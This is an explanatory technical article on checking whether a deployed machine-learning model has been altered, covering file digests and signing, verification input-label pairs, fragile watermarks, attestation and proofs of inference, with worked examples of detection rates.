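# Checking whether a deployed model has been changed: hash values and (sample, label) pairs

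## What a verification key is and who uses it

A verification key is data that someone records from a trusted model and uses later to test whether the model now running is still the same one. Companies need such keys because they often run their models on other people's computers. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise traffic signs, uploads it to a cloud service, and pays the service to answer queries from cars. A month later the company sends in a photograph of an ordinary stop sign and gets back "stop". This correct answer doesn't show that the uploaded model produced it. A model altered to misread stop signs only when they carry a certain sticker would give the same answer, and so, very probably, would a compressed copy that costs the service less to run. To tell these models from the original, the company needs data that it recorded before the upload.

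In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) built a version of this case. They took a seven-layer network that correctly classified 95.6% of the images in a standard traffic-sign collection and trained it further on malicious examples until it classified 87.3% of stop signs as "Speed 100km". Such an attacker tries to preserve the accuracy on all other signs, so a customer who tests a few signs at random may well not notice the change.

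### Models, labels and access

The traffic-sign model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He et al. write the model as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the set of weights. If somebody changes $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the cloud service answers with $f_{\theta'}$, and the customer wants to know whether $f_{\theta'}$ is the same as $f_\theta$. The original $f_\theta$ is called the reference model. The deployed model is the one that answers queries, whether or not it has been changed.

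Some services return a probability for every class, some return a short ranked list, and some return only the top-1 label, the class the model ranks highest. If the probability of "stop" falls from 0.97 to 0.91, a customer who sees probabilities can notice the change, but the top-1 label is still "stop". *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a service that returns only the top-1 label as the worst case for anyone checking a model. The top-1 label changes only when an input ends up on the other side of a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another.

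White-box access means being able to read a model's weights, while black-box access means only being able to send it inputs and see its outputs. The company in the example has white-box access to the reference model on its own machines and black-box access to the deployed one. Making a key and checking it can require different kinds of access, and Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, sort methods by the access needed for each. The method in *VerIDeep* needs the weights to make the key but only queries to check it. Other methods need the weights at both stages or at neither. Gao and colleagues found no method that makes a key from queries alone and then reads the weights to check it, which is unsurprising, since anyone who can read the deployed weights has easier ways to check the model.

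### The parties, and where a model can change

Wang et al. distinguish four parties. A developer trains the model, and an agent, or broker, sells access to it, often without seeing the weights. A cloud provider stores and runs the model, and end users send it queries. He et al. merge the developer and the agent into one customer, as in the traffic-sign example. The parties' interests diverge because the customer pays per query while the provider bears the cost of computing each answer. The end user usually has no reference model for comparison.

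A model can change at three points on its way to the user. An attacker can exploit a weakness in the network protocol or the upload interface and alter the file in transit. Once the file has arrived, a flaw in the cloud's storage or in an operating-system image can let an intruder swap it. The provider itself, which has full read and write access, can also answer queries with a different model. Both teams assume nothing about which of these happens or how much the model is altered. Testing the deployed model's answers covers all three points at once, which is much of the test's appeal to a customer who can't observe any of them.

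Six changes matter most:

- A backdoor, or trojan, makes the model return an attacker's chosen label whenever the input contains a secret trigger: in an example that He and colleagues give, a face-recognition network identifies anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses as the same man.
- Targeted misclassification makes the model err on one class, such as stop signs, usually because an attacker has trained it further on poisoned examples.
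- Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, shifts the weights whether or not the person doing it means any harm.
- Compression deletes weights or stores them at lower precision, and He and colleagues cite a case in which it cut the storage of an image classifier by a factor of 49 for a loss of 0.33% in accuracy.
- Replacement puts a different and cheaper model behind the same interface.
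- Accidental corruption damages the stored file, and a customer whose provider does not check its storage may learn of it only on retrieving the model.

Ordinary testing is bad at detecting most of these changes. The customer does not know the trigger of a backdoor or the target of a poisoning attack, and good compression barely changes the model's answers on normal inputs. He and colleagues leave aside attacks that lower accuracy across all classes, because a batch of ordinary test images exposes them.

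A verification key tests whether a model has changed, not how well it performs. A customer who paid for a larger model has reason to object to a compressed one, even if its accuracy is nearly the same. Some owners want a more lenient test. Gao and colleagues describe a "semi-fragile" scheme that lets light pruning (deleting unimportant weights) pass and flags only malicious changes such as backdoors. They say it is difficult to tune the scheme to separate benign from harmful changes in different situations.

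Replacement is also a current concern for people who buy access to language models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models through undocumented routes. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 gave answers whose patterns most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. The paper notes that such a match supports substitution but doesn't prove it. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that substitutes only some of the time, sending a fraction $\rho$ of requests to a cheaper model. At $\rho = 0.1$, a single test query has a 90% chance of reaching the advertised model.

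Developers who release their weights also need a way to check for changes, because other firms then run the model under the developer's name. One example is Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors and that users had no easy way to check. With a later model, K2.6, the company released a tool for testing whether a vendor runs the model properly, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists official scores for comparison, such as 98.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. A benchmark score is a less precise check than a verification key, because two different models can earn the same score. But in both cases, the developer records a result from the original model and someone else compares a later result with it.

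### Digests and verification pairs

One kind of key is a digest, the short, fixed-length string that a hash function produces from a file of any length. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits. A digest works as a key because the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that it is difficult to find two different inputs $x_1 \neq x_2$ with $Hash(x_1) = Hash(x_2)$ (*Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, 2021). In practice, altering even one weight in the file changes the digest. The company computes the digest of its traffic-sign model before the upload, and later somebody computes it again from the file in the cloud and compares the two. This check requires reading the file, and it covers only that file, which is not necessarily the one answering queries. The 2021 paper stores the digest in the weights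 of one of the model's layers, in a way that lets it be extracted later.

The other kind of key is a set of verification pairs, each an input stored with the label that the reference model gives it. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the key is

$$\{(s_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{V}, \qquad r_i = f(s_i),$$

where $f$ is the reference model, $s_i$ an input, $r_i$ its label and $V$ the number of pairs. The checker sends each $s_i$ to the deployed model $f'$ and declares the model changed if $f'(s_i) \neq r_i$ for any $i$. One mismatch is enough. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) applies the same strict rule to its own set of stored inputs. If every label agrees, the checker has learned that the two models coincide on $V$ inputs, out of the astronomically many images a camera could produce.

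With so few inputs, it matters a great deal which ones the company chooses. It could photograph some signs and store the labels. It could use trigger pairs, whose labels the owner chooses and trains the model to give. For example, the model might learn to label an odd pattern "yield". Or the company could search for sensitive samples, inputs whose outputs are more likely than those of ordinary inputs to change when the weights change. Sensitive samples take work to find but, unlike trigger pairs, don't require altering the model before its release.

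Researchers score such keys using several measures. The flip rate is the share of all combinations of an input and a modified model in which the label differs from the reference model's. The detection rate is the share of trials in which at least one pair in a set gives a changed label. These two rates can differ widely. For example, if exactly one label changes in every set of ten pairs, the flip rate is 10% and the detection rate is 100%. The false alarm rate measures how often the check reports a change in a model whose weights nobody has altered.

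### Private and public verification

In private verification, the checking is done by the owner or by a provider everyone assumes is honest. A digest works well in this case, but much less well when the provider is the suspect, because a dishonest provider can keep a copy of the original file and compute the digest from that. He et al. point out that downloading the whole model is no better, since the provider can hand back the original while serving something else. One response is attestation, a signed statement, usually from trusted hardware, of what code and data a machine has loaded. The customer then has to trust the maker of the hardware instead of the provider.

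Public verification lets any user check the model, including an end user who has never seen the weights, and it takes into account that the provider may lie. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, an independent server holds a large pool of verification pairs. A user pays for a few of them (about seven in their experiments), sends the inputs to the service as if they were ordinary queries, and compares the returned labels with those in the pairs.

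Because the provider may be dishonest, the test inputs have to look like normal traffic. Otherwise, the provider could recognise them and tamper with the answers before returning them. Each pair also has to be discarded after use, because a provider that has collected the pairs can train its altered model to return the recorded labels. The user still has to trust the operator of the independent server, because that server receives the licensed model and a sample of data similar to its training data.

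Wang and colleagues class the earlier methods as private and describe them as assuming a trusted provider. The second claim is not quite right for *VerIDeep*, which lists a dishonest cloud provider among its attackers. Its method is private because whoever makes the key needs the reference model's weights. The customer in the traffic-sign case has those weights, but a driver does not.

### Integrity and ownership

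The methods described so far check integrity, meaning whether a deployed model is still the same model. Related work checks ownership, meaning whether a model is a copy of one's own. Both store inputs with expected labels, and the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" are used for both. However, the stored labels should still match after someone modifies the model if the purpose is to prove ownership, whereas a mismatch should reveal the modification if the purpose is to check integrity.

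An owner who suspects theft expects the thief to have altered the model, so the mark has to be robust. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) requires it to survive fine-tuning, pruning, quantization (storage at lower precision) and compression. An integrity check instead needs a fragile mark, which any modification should break. The ownership scheme *DAWN* (2019) can recognise a suspected copy that gets more than half of about 50 stored labels wrong, whereas the integrity rule above reports a change after a single wrong label.

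The term "surrogate model" is particularly confusing because it has two meanings. In *PublicCheck*, a surrogate is a model that an adversary derives from the original and puts in its place. In *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and *DAWN*, it is a copy that someone makes by querying the original many times and training a new model on the answers, which leaves the original unchanged. An integrity check is meant to show that a surrogate differs from the original, while an ownership check is meant to show that the surrogate resembles it.

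Shen and colleagues tried using MiSentry, an integrity method, as an ownership test. They measured how well it separated copied models from independently trained ones by AUC, the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen copy above a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. MiSentry scored between 47% and 61% across four network designs, and they conclude that integrity fingerprints do not survive this kind of copying. The experiment alone is weak evidence for that, because four established ownership methods, which the team had to re-implement from their descriptions, also did poorly, scoring 41% to 80%. But the conclusion is what one would expect anyway, because a copy trained from scratch on another model's answers has different weights and a somewhat different decision boundary, and a fragile key is meant to break under far smaller changes.

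According to *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), passing an ownership test does not by itself establish legal title or copying, and failing one does not rule out ownership. *DAWN* describes a simple way to cheat, in which someone who has the suspect model and another model looks for inputs on which the two disagree, stores the suspect model's labels, and presents these as a watermark that had been there from the start. The 2025 paper's remedy is for the owner to commit to the verification material before releasing the model. Timing also matters for integrity checks, because a key recorded from a service after the model has changed will match the changed model perfectly.

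## Hash checks: what a matching digest proves

For the traffic-sign model, the digest check has five steps:

1. The company serialises the model, which means writing the weights to a file in a fixed order and number format. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 becomes the four bytes 3F 00 00 00 (in hexadecimal).
2. It runs SHA-256 over the file to get the digest.
3. It signs the digest with a private key that nobody else holds, and publishes the digest and the signature.
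4. Whoever is about to load the model checks the signature with the company's public key and computes the digest of the file on disk.
5. If the two digests differ in even one bit, the loading program rejects the file.

Without the signature, an intruder who replaced the model file could replace the published digest as well.

Models usually take up several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends a signed manifest that lists a digest for each file. Separate digests let a machine hash the files in parallel and let a user check only the files they need. The verifier accepts the files in use only if they all match. The coalition advises users to check right after downloading and ideally again just before loading the model into memory, because somebody could swap a file in between.

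### How strong SHA-256 is

Collision resistance is one of three properties that make a hash function secure, according to *Hash Functions* by NIST, the US standards institute. Another is second-preimage resistance, which means nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest as a given input. The third is preimage resistance, which means nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest. NIST rates each property in bits, and a strength of $k$ bits means an attack takes about $2^k$ hash computations.

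An attacker who wants to pass off an altered model under a digest that the company has already published needs a second preimage. For SHA-256, the strength against this attack depends slightly on the length of the file:

$$256 - L(M), \qquad L(M) = \log_2\frac{\mathrm{len}(M)}{512},$$

where $\mathrm{len}(M)$ is the length in bits. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a language model of 131.43 GB in the company's catalogue. Hashed as a single file, it has an $L(M)$ of about 31, so the attack would take about $2^{225}$ computations.

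Collisions matter when the attacker also prepares the original file. A dishonest contractor could try to build a clean model and a backdoored one with the same digest, submit the clean one for audit and deliver the other. SHA-256 has 128 bits of collision resistance, so finding such a pair would take about $2^{128}$ hash computations, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion hashes per second. The older SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

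Preimage resistance at 256 bits means that publishing a digest doesn't reveal the weights. Someone who already has a suspected copy of the file can still use the digest to check whether it matches.

A match does not mathematically prove that two files are equal, because there are far more possible model files than 256-bit digests, so collisions exist. But the chance of an undetected change is so small that other parts of the check, such as keeping the private key safe, deserve much more worry.

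Even the smallest change to a weight alters about half the bits in the digest. Flipping the lowest bit of the weight 0.5 turns it into about 0.50000006, a difference that ordinary test images are unlikely to reveal. Each of the 256 bits in the new digest has a roughly even chance of differing from the old one, so about 128 change, with a standard deviation of 8. *DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) gives two pairs of 128-bit hash values, each pair taken before and after an attack. The values differ in 64 bits in one pair and 66 in the other.

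Flipping the highest exponent bit of the same weight turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which could ruin the model, and about half of the digest's bits change again. The verifier therefore can't infer the size of the change from the number of differing bits.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that two files had the same bytes when somebody hashed them. It doesn't show that the code around the weights is unchanged. For example, a traffic-sign classifier outputs a class number, and a separate list translates that number into a label such as "stop". An intruder who edits the list can make the service return "Speed 100km" for every stop sign without changing the weights. An intruder could also alter the results by editing the code that crops and scales the camera's images. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring point out in *ShadowLogic* (2025) that a digest of the weights alone also misses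 changes to the computation graph, the sequence of operations that the model applies to its input.

A broader manifest closes part of this gap. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into the units a language model processes. The software that loads and runs these files still needs a separate check.

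A match also doesn't show that the original model was sound. If the company unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the digest of its backdoored model will still match. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It also warns that an insider can tamper with a model after training but before publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

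A developer can add signed claims about the model, such as its score on a benchmark. The signature shows who made the claims, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe them.

### When a mismatch means little

A mismatch shows that the bytes differ. It doesn't show that anyone attacked the model, or even that any output has changed.

Saving the same weights in another format changes the file's digest. Model hubs, the websites that distribute models, often offer one model both as a Safetensors file and as a pickle, Python's general format for stored objects. The two formats arrange and label the numbers differently. Even the order of bytes within a number can vary. For example, 0.5 is 3F 00 00 00 in one convention and 00 00 00 3F in another. A program that reads both files correctly recovers exactly the same weights, so treating the mismatched digests as evidence of a changed model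 would raise a false alarm.

The developer can avoid the problem by signing each format separately, or by hashing the weights in one agreed order and number format, whatever file they came from. The second method requires the verifier to trust the conversion program. By contrast, saving the weights at lower precision usually changes the numbers themselves through rounding.

The other example does change the weights. Many networks contain ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and replace a negative result with zero. For inputs $x$, incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$, the unit contributes

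$$v \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

to the next layer. Now double $w$ and $b$ and halve $v$. Since $\max(0, 2z) = 2\max(0, z)$, the new contribution is

$$\frac{v}{2} \cdot \max(0,\; 2w \cdot x + 2b) = v \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

With $w = (0.5, -0.25)$, $b = 0.25$ and $v = 3$, the input $(2, 1)$ gives a weighted sum of 1, and the unit contributes 3. After the change, $w = (1, -0.5)$, $b = 0.5$ and $v = 1.5$, so the sum is 2 and the contribution is still 3. For the input $(0, 3)$, the sums before and after the change are both negative, so both contributions are zero.

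If the unit has several outgoing weights, all of them must be halved. On a computer the equality is exact, unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format, because doubling and halving change only a number's exponent. Using a factor of three could introduce small rounding differences.

This change can be made to any selection of units in a layer, so a layer of 512 such units has $2^{512}$ versions that compute the same function from different files. Comparing digests reveals any of these edits, but no set of verification pairs can, because the labels stay the same. A customer has grounds for complaint if the contract requires the exact file, but loses nothing if it requires only the same answers.

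### Signing in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released OMS in June 2025. OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so developers don't have to repackage their models. Each entry in the manifest pairs a file's path with its digest, as Red Hat explains in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Developers can sign with a key they already have, a company certificate, or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

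The short-lived certificate guards against an attacker stealing a long-lived key and signing malicious models with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of the signing library, describes how the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The company can also use the log to detect models that a rogue insider has signed in its name, but only if someone watches it.

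NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. To check one, a user installs the open-source verification tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate from an NVIDIA server and runs the tool. A first-time user therefore relies on that server being genuine. NVIDIA also recommends checking the tool's digest, since a tampered tool could approve any model.

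Google has tried a more automatic arrangement with Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload using the uploader's account identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Model authors don't have to do anything new, but a signature made at upload can't reveal earlier tampering on the author's own machine.

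The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true if users verify the signature and know whose signature to expect. But a distributor can still hand out an old version with known flaws, because its signature remains valid, so users also need to know which version is current.

### Weights in memory

A check at load time covers the file on disk, but the running model uses a copy in memory, where a hardware fault or an attack can flip bits after the check. As the exponent bit example showed, one flip can change a weight enormously.

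An operator can guard against this by repeatedly hashing the weights in memory. According to Red Hat, the signing library can hash content in memory as well as files. The operator needs to record a new reference digest right after a verified load, because the loading program may have rearranged the weights or converted them to another precision. The reference digest and the checking program must also be out of the attacker's reach.

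The amount of hashing required depends on how quickly the operator wants to catch a change. If a machine can hash 2 GB per second, one pass over NVIDIA's 131.43 GB example takes about 66 seconds. If the machine hashes small blocks separately and runs continuously, it will catch a flipped bit after about 33 seconds on average, but it will use memory bandwidth that the model needs to answer queries. Checking once an hour uses much less bandwidth, but a change then goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, during which the service may return wrong answers.

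Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification*, another account of PublicCheck, that five test queries are more practical than frequent hashing. The queries do take less computation, but hashing catches every bit flip that is still present when the block is read, whereas a test query catches only a flip that changes the label the model returns for it.

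### Check values hidden in the weights

A separate signature can get lost or be deleted by an attacker, and a customer with many models has to store many signatures. DeepiSign and its successor DeepiSign-G avoid this by hiding the check value in the weights, as does the reversible scheme from 2021. Both DeepiSign schemes hide a message and a digest of that message, not a digest of the weights, and rely on any change to the weights damaging the hidden bits.

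In *DeepiSign*, Abuadbba and colleagues hide a message and its SHA-256 digest separately in each layer of an image classifier. A wavelet transform splits the layer's weights into 32 bands, from broad patterns to fine detail. The method leaves the 16 bands that matter most for rebuilding the weights unchanged. In the others, it scales the numbers up to positive values and overwrites their two lowest bits with bits of the message and digest. A secret list of 256 values determines where the bits go. Reversing the transform gives a usable layer with up to 1 KB hidden in it.

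To verify the model, someone with the secret list extracts the message and the digest, hashes the message and compares the result with the extracted digest. The team also reports the bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that come out wrong. A rate near 50% means the hidden data has turned into noise, since random bits are wrong half the time.

Hiding two bits per position did not change accuracy on any of three image collections. On ImageNet, the hardest of the three, accuracy stayed at 67.71% with two bits and fell to 67.63% with three. Bit error rates rose to between 46% and 63% when the team retrained the models on backdoored images, and to between 54% and 71% after ordinary fine-tuning. The check correctly rejected the altered models for all four network designs. However, both attacks retrain the network, so they are fairly easy to detect with a fragile mark.

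Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, tested smaller edits and extended the method to text classifiers. They replaced the wavelets with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which is faster and leaves more room for hidden data. For two weights $a$ and $b$ it gives

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

and larger blocks repeat the same step. A secret key shuffles all the model's weights into blocks of up to 2,048. The method transforms each block, converts the results (called coefficients) to integers, and hides bits in about 1% of them before reversing everything.

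Changing one weight shifts every coefficient in its block, so a few hidden bits are enough to detect the change. A full block holds about 20 hidden bits. If a change scrambles them all, each bit still has an even chance of matching, so the probability of missing the change is about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million.

In a test on a face-recognition network, accuracy was 77.84% with and without the hidden data. After a single batch of malicious retraining, the backdoor worked on only 1.50% of trigger images, but the bit error rate was already 48.90%. The team also zeroed the 512 weights leading to the "Stop" class in a traffic-sign model and found a bit error rate of 4.34%. This is close to the rate expected from the method's design, because the shuffle spreads the 512 weights over roughly 9% of the model's 5,400 or so blocks, and about half of the hidden bits in those blocks should be wrong.

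In the test that changed the fewest weights, the team added random noise to 0.00001% of a network's 11 million weights, or about one weight. The check still detected the change, with an error rate of 0.0099%, or about 11 wrong bits. The paper presents this as a minor modification, but the noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is very large compared with a typical weight. The test therefore shows that the method can detect changes to very few weights, but it provides little evidence that the method can detect very small changes in their values.

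The method can miss very small changes. In an example from the paper, it stores coefficients in steps of $10^{-7}$. Changing one weight by $\delta$ shifts each coefficient in a full block by $\delta/\sqrt{2048}$, or about $\delta/45$. If the shift is less than half a step, rounding removes it and the hidden bits stay the same. In this example, the method would miss a change to one weight of less than about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but a SHA-256 digest of the file would reveal it.

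Hiding the check value also creates a secret to protect. An ordinary digest can be public, but anyone who learns the *DeepiSign* list or the DeepiSign-G key can alter the model and embed a fresh, valid message. Both methods also share a weakness with ordinary digests when the provider is dishonest, because the verifier has to read the weights.

### A provider that hashes one file and serves another

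The main objection to hash checks remains that a dishonest provider could hash a spare copy of the original model. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason hash values don't suit public verification.

The customer can get slightly stronger evidence by sending a random number and asking for the digest of that number followed by the model file. The provider can't answer with a stored digest, so it needs access to the full original when the request arrives. This removes the incentive to compress the model to save storage. But a provider that wants to save on computation can still keep the original on a cheap disk and answer queries with a smaller model.

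Attestation offers a stronger guarantee. A processor with an isolated, protected area of memory hashes the program loaded there and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The program then hashes the weights as it loads them. The customer checks the manufacturer's certificate, the program's digest and the weights' digest, and sends queries over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The connection must end there because otherwise the provider could run one attested machine for inspection and use a different one to answer queries.

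The provider has to buy suitable hardware, and moving data in and out of protected memory slows the model down. Every legitimate software update changes the program's digest, so somebody has to review the new version and publish its digest. The customer must trust the manufacturer's keys and chip design, and trust that the attested program sends each query to the model it has hashed. The provider also has physical possession of the machine, which gives it far better opportunities to attack the hardware than an outsider has. As of 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI still listed combining model signing with this kind of protected computing as future work.

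Cryptographic proofs of inference don't need trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that, like a digest, fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider sends each answer $y$ to an input $x$ with a proof that $y = f_\theta(x)$ for the committed weights $\theta$. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

An older trick for checking matrix multiplication shows how checking a calculation can be cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying an $n \times n$ weight matrix $W$ by an $n \times n$ batch of inputs $X$ gives $Y$. The customer picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

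$$W(Xr) = Yr.$$

A correct $Y$ always passes, and a wrong one fails with high probability. The test takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, or about 1,365 times fewer for $n = 4096$. The customer needs $W$ to run this simple version. With a cryptographic proof that ties the calculation to the commitment, the weights can remain secret.

The provider does most of the extra computation, because proving an answer takes much more work than computing it. Proof systems typically work with whole numbers, so the developer may have to round the weights first, in which case the proof covers the rounded model. Steps such as ReLU, which compare numbers instead of adding or multiplying them, need additional proof techniques. The customer no longer has to trust a chip maker, but still relies on the cryptography, the software that implements it, and the developer having committed to the right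 weights.

Proving only a random sample of answers reduces the cost. The provider must first fix its answers and only then learn which ones it has to prove. If it substitutes a cheaper model for a share $\rho$ of requests and has to prove a share $q$ of its answers, the chance of catching it within $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - q\rho)^n.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, the customer has a 63% chance of catching the provider within 1,000 requests and a 95% chance within 3,000. The provider has to prove only about 30 of those 3,000 answers.

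Both replies require the provider to cooperate by installing the hardware or generating the proofs. A customer whose provider does neither has only black-box access and has to use verification pairs to look for changes in the model's answers.

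## Why a changed label reveals a changed model

To test a service through its answers alone, the company sends the inputs of its $n$ stored pairs $(s_i, r_i)$, with $r_i = f(s_i)$, to the deployed model $f'$ and counts the labels that differ:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f'(s_i) \neq r_i].$$

Each term is 1 if the new label differs from the stored one and 0 otherwise. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the company reports a change if $D$ is at least 1.

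### What a mismatch proves and what a match proves

If $f'$ and $f$ are the same function, then $f'(s_i) = f(s_i) = r_i$ for every $i$, and $D$ is zero. A single mismatch therefore proves that the two functions differ. The proof assumes deterministic inference (the same model always returns the same label for the same input), which isn't always true of real services. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, conclude that the test can't raise a false alarm under this assumption.

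The function being tested covers everything between the query and the answer, including the list of class names and the code that crops the images. The test can therefore detect changes that a hash of the weights would miss, but the company can't tell from it which part of the service has changed.

If all the labels match, the model may still have changed. The new weights may compute the same function, as in the ReLU example. The model's scores may have changed, but not by enough to alter a label. Or labels may have changed only on inputs that the company didn't send.

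Le Merrer and Trédan ran into these limits with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They compressed it by setting weights below a threshold to zero, and raised the threshold in steps of 0.001. At 0.003 the weights had changed, but accuracy on the 10,000 test images was still 98.49%. Le Merrer and Trédan treat the two models as indistinguishable on the test images, but equal accuracy doesn't quite show this, because one image could have become wrong while another became right. At 0.004 accuracy had fallen by 0.02 percentage points, a net loss of two images, so some labels must have changed, but the labels of the stored inputs had all stayed the same.

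### A two-dimensional example

A classifier with two input numbers shows which inputs are worth storing. Its score is $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $w = (1, -1)$, and its label is the sign of the score. The decision boundary is the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the score is zero. Now suppose somebody changes the first weight by 2%, either down to 0.98 or up to 1.02. The scores of three inputs change as follows:

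| Input | Original, $w = (1, -1)$ | $w = (0.98, -1)$ | $w = (1.02, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| (1.01, 1.00) | 0.01 | −0.0102 (label flips) | 0.0302 |
| (1.00, 1.01) | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 (label flips) |

The input (2, 1) is far from the boundary and keeps its label in both cases. The first weight would have to fall below 0.5 to change it. The label of (1.01, 1.00) flips if the weight falls below about 0.990, but no increase in the weight can flip it. The input (1.00, 1.01) is on the other side of the boundary, and its label flips if the weight exceeds 1.01. Storing the last two inputs together makes it possible to detect any change of more than about 1% to the first weight, in either direction.

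A good input has a score that is close to zero and changes a lot when the weights change. If the weights change by $\Delta w$, the score changes by $\Delta w \cdot x$, so the same edit affects some inputs more than others. The input (10.01, 10.00) also has a score of 0.01, but its label flips when the first weight falls below 0.999, a change of only 0.1%.

In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024), Gao, Tang and colleagues set the same two requirements for inputs for large networks. They also store inputs on both sides of a boundary, because nobody knows in advance which way it will move.

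Even two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can keep their labels after a change, because a boundary can move in one place but not in another. Suppose the altered classifier has the score $1.02x_1 - x_2 - 0.02$. Its boundary has tilted but still passes through the point (1, 1), between the two stored inputs. Their new scores are 0.0102 and −0.01, so both keep their labels. Farther along the boundary, the score of the input (3.00, 3.01) changes from −0.01 to 0.03, so its label flips. A key for a real network therefore needs inputs near many parts of the network's boundaries.

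Some changes leave every label the same, so no stored input can detect them. For example, doubling both weights to $(2, -2)$ doubles every score but doesn't change its sign, which determines the label. Le Merrer and Trédan describe the ideal key as a single input whose label changes under every possible attack, and consider finding one very unlikely. No such input exists in this small example, because an input whose label changes when the weight falls keeps its label when the weight rises.

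Rounding can also cause problems for inputs close to a boundary. If the company stored (1.01, 1.00) to one decimal place, it would become (1.0, 1.0), which lies exactly on the boundary. Image files cause the same problem because they usually store each colour value in 8 bits. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) therefore rounds all its test images to 8 bits. The company should record the label that the model gives the rounded image, since that is the image it will later send. Otherwise, the rounding could change the label and cause a false alarm.

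### How many pairs the company needs

Suppose the company has a large pool of possible inputs, and a particular altered model gives a different label on a share $p$ of them. An input drawn at random keeps its label with probability $1 - p$. If the company draws $n$ inputs independently, they all keep their labels with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of detecting the change is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

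To reach a detection probability of $c$, the company needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

pairs, rounded up to a whole number.

| Flip probability $p$ | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | Pairs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 459 |
| 0.07 | 30.4% | 51.6% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 64 |
| 0.3 | 83.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 13 |
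| 0.5 | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |

Le Merrer and Trédan derive the same formula but round down, so they give 458 and 6 pairs for the first and last rows. Six pairs at $p = 0.5$ reach 98.4%, just short of the target.

The two-dimensional classifier shows how much the choice of inputs matters. If its inputs are spread evenly over the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, lowering the first weight to 0.98 changes the labels of exactly 1% of them, those in the thin wedge between the old and new boundaries. A company that tested random inputs would need 459 of them for a 99% chance of detecting the change. One input in the wedge would be enough to detect it, but the company has to choose that input before it knows where the wedge will be.

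One advantage of random inputs is that the company can draw them from its normal traffic and estimate how often the altered model gives different labels there. If the labels differed on 3% or more of that traffic, 100 random inputs would all match less than 5% of the time, so after 100 matches the company can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 3%. Inputs chosen for being close to a boundary don't support this estimate, because they don't represent normal traffic. Neither method provides much evidence about a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in normal traffic.

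If the provider sends only a fraction $\rho$ of requests to the altered model, as in the substitution case described earlier, the probability that a query returns a flipped label falls from $p$ to $\rho p$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, this probability is 0.05, and the company needs 90 pairs instead of 7 for a 99% chance of detection.

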